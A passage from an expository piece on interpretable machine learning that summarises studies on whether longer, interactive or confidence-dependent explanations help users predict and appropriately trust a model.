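All these additions make the explanation longer. A four-layer path with five clusters per layer starts as four numbers. With soft membership, distances, a confidence score and the share of the cell that agrees, it grows to 26 numbers, not counting any disagreeing images or counterfactuals.

Giving users more information doesn't necessarily improve their understanding of a model. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, LIME alone improved users' predictions on earnings records by 11.3 points, while LIME combined with three other explanations improved them by 0.3. Different people used each version and the margins of error are wide, so the extra explanations may not have caused the smaller gain, but they brought no visible benefit. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite an earlier finding that people predict a model less accurately from longer explanations.

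Letting people ask for what they need can limit the length. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of their law students explore different explanations of the bail model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the 9% who trusted it after seeing its own rules. The sample is tiny, and the approach depends on users knowing what to ask.

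Another way is to add detail only where the model is unsure. Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for both classes when the model's confidence was below a threshold, and for only the predicted class when it was above. As intended, people agreed with the model less often on the uncertain cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because someone who doubts the model's answer still has to find the right one.
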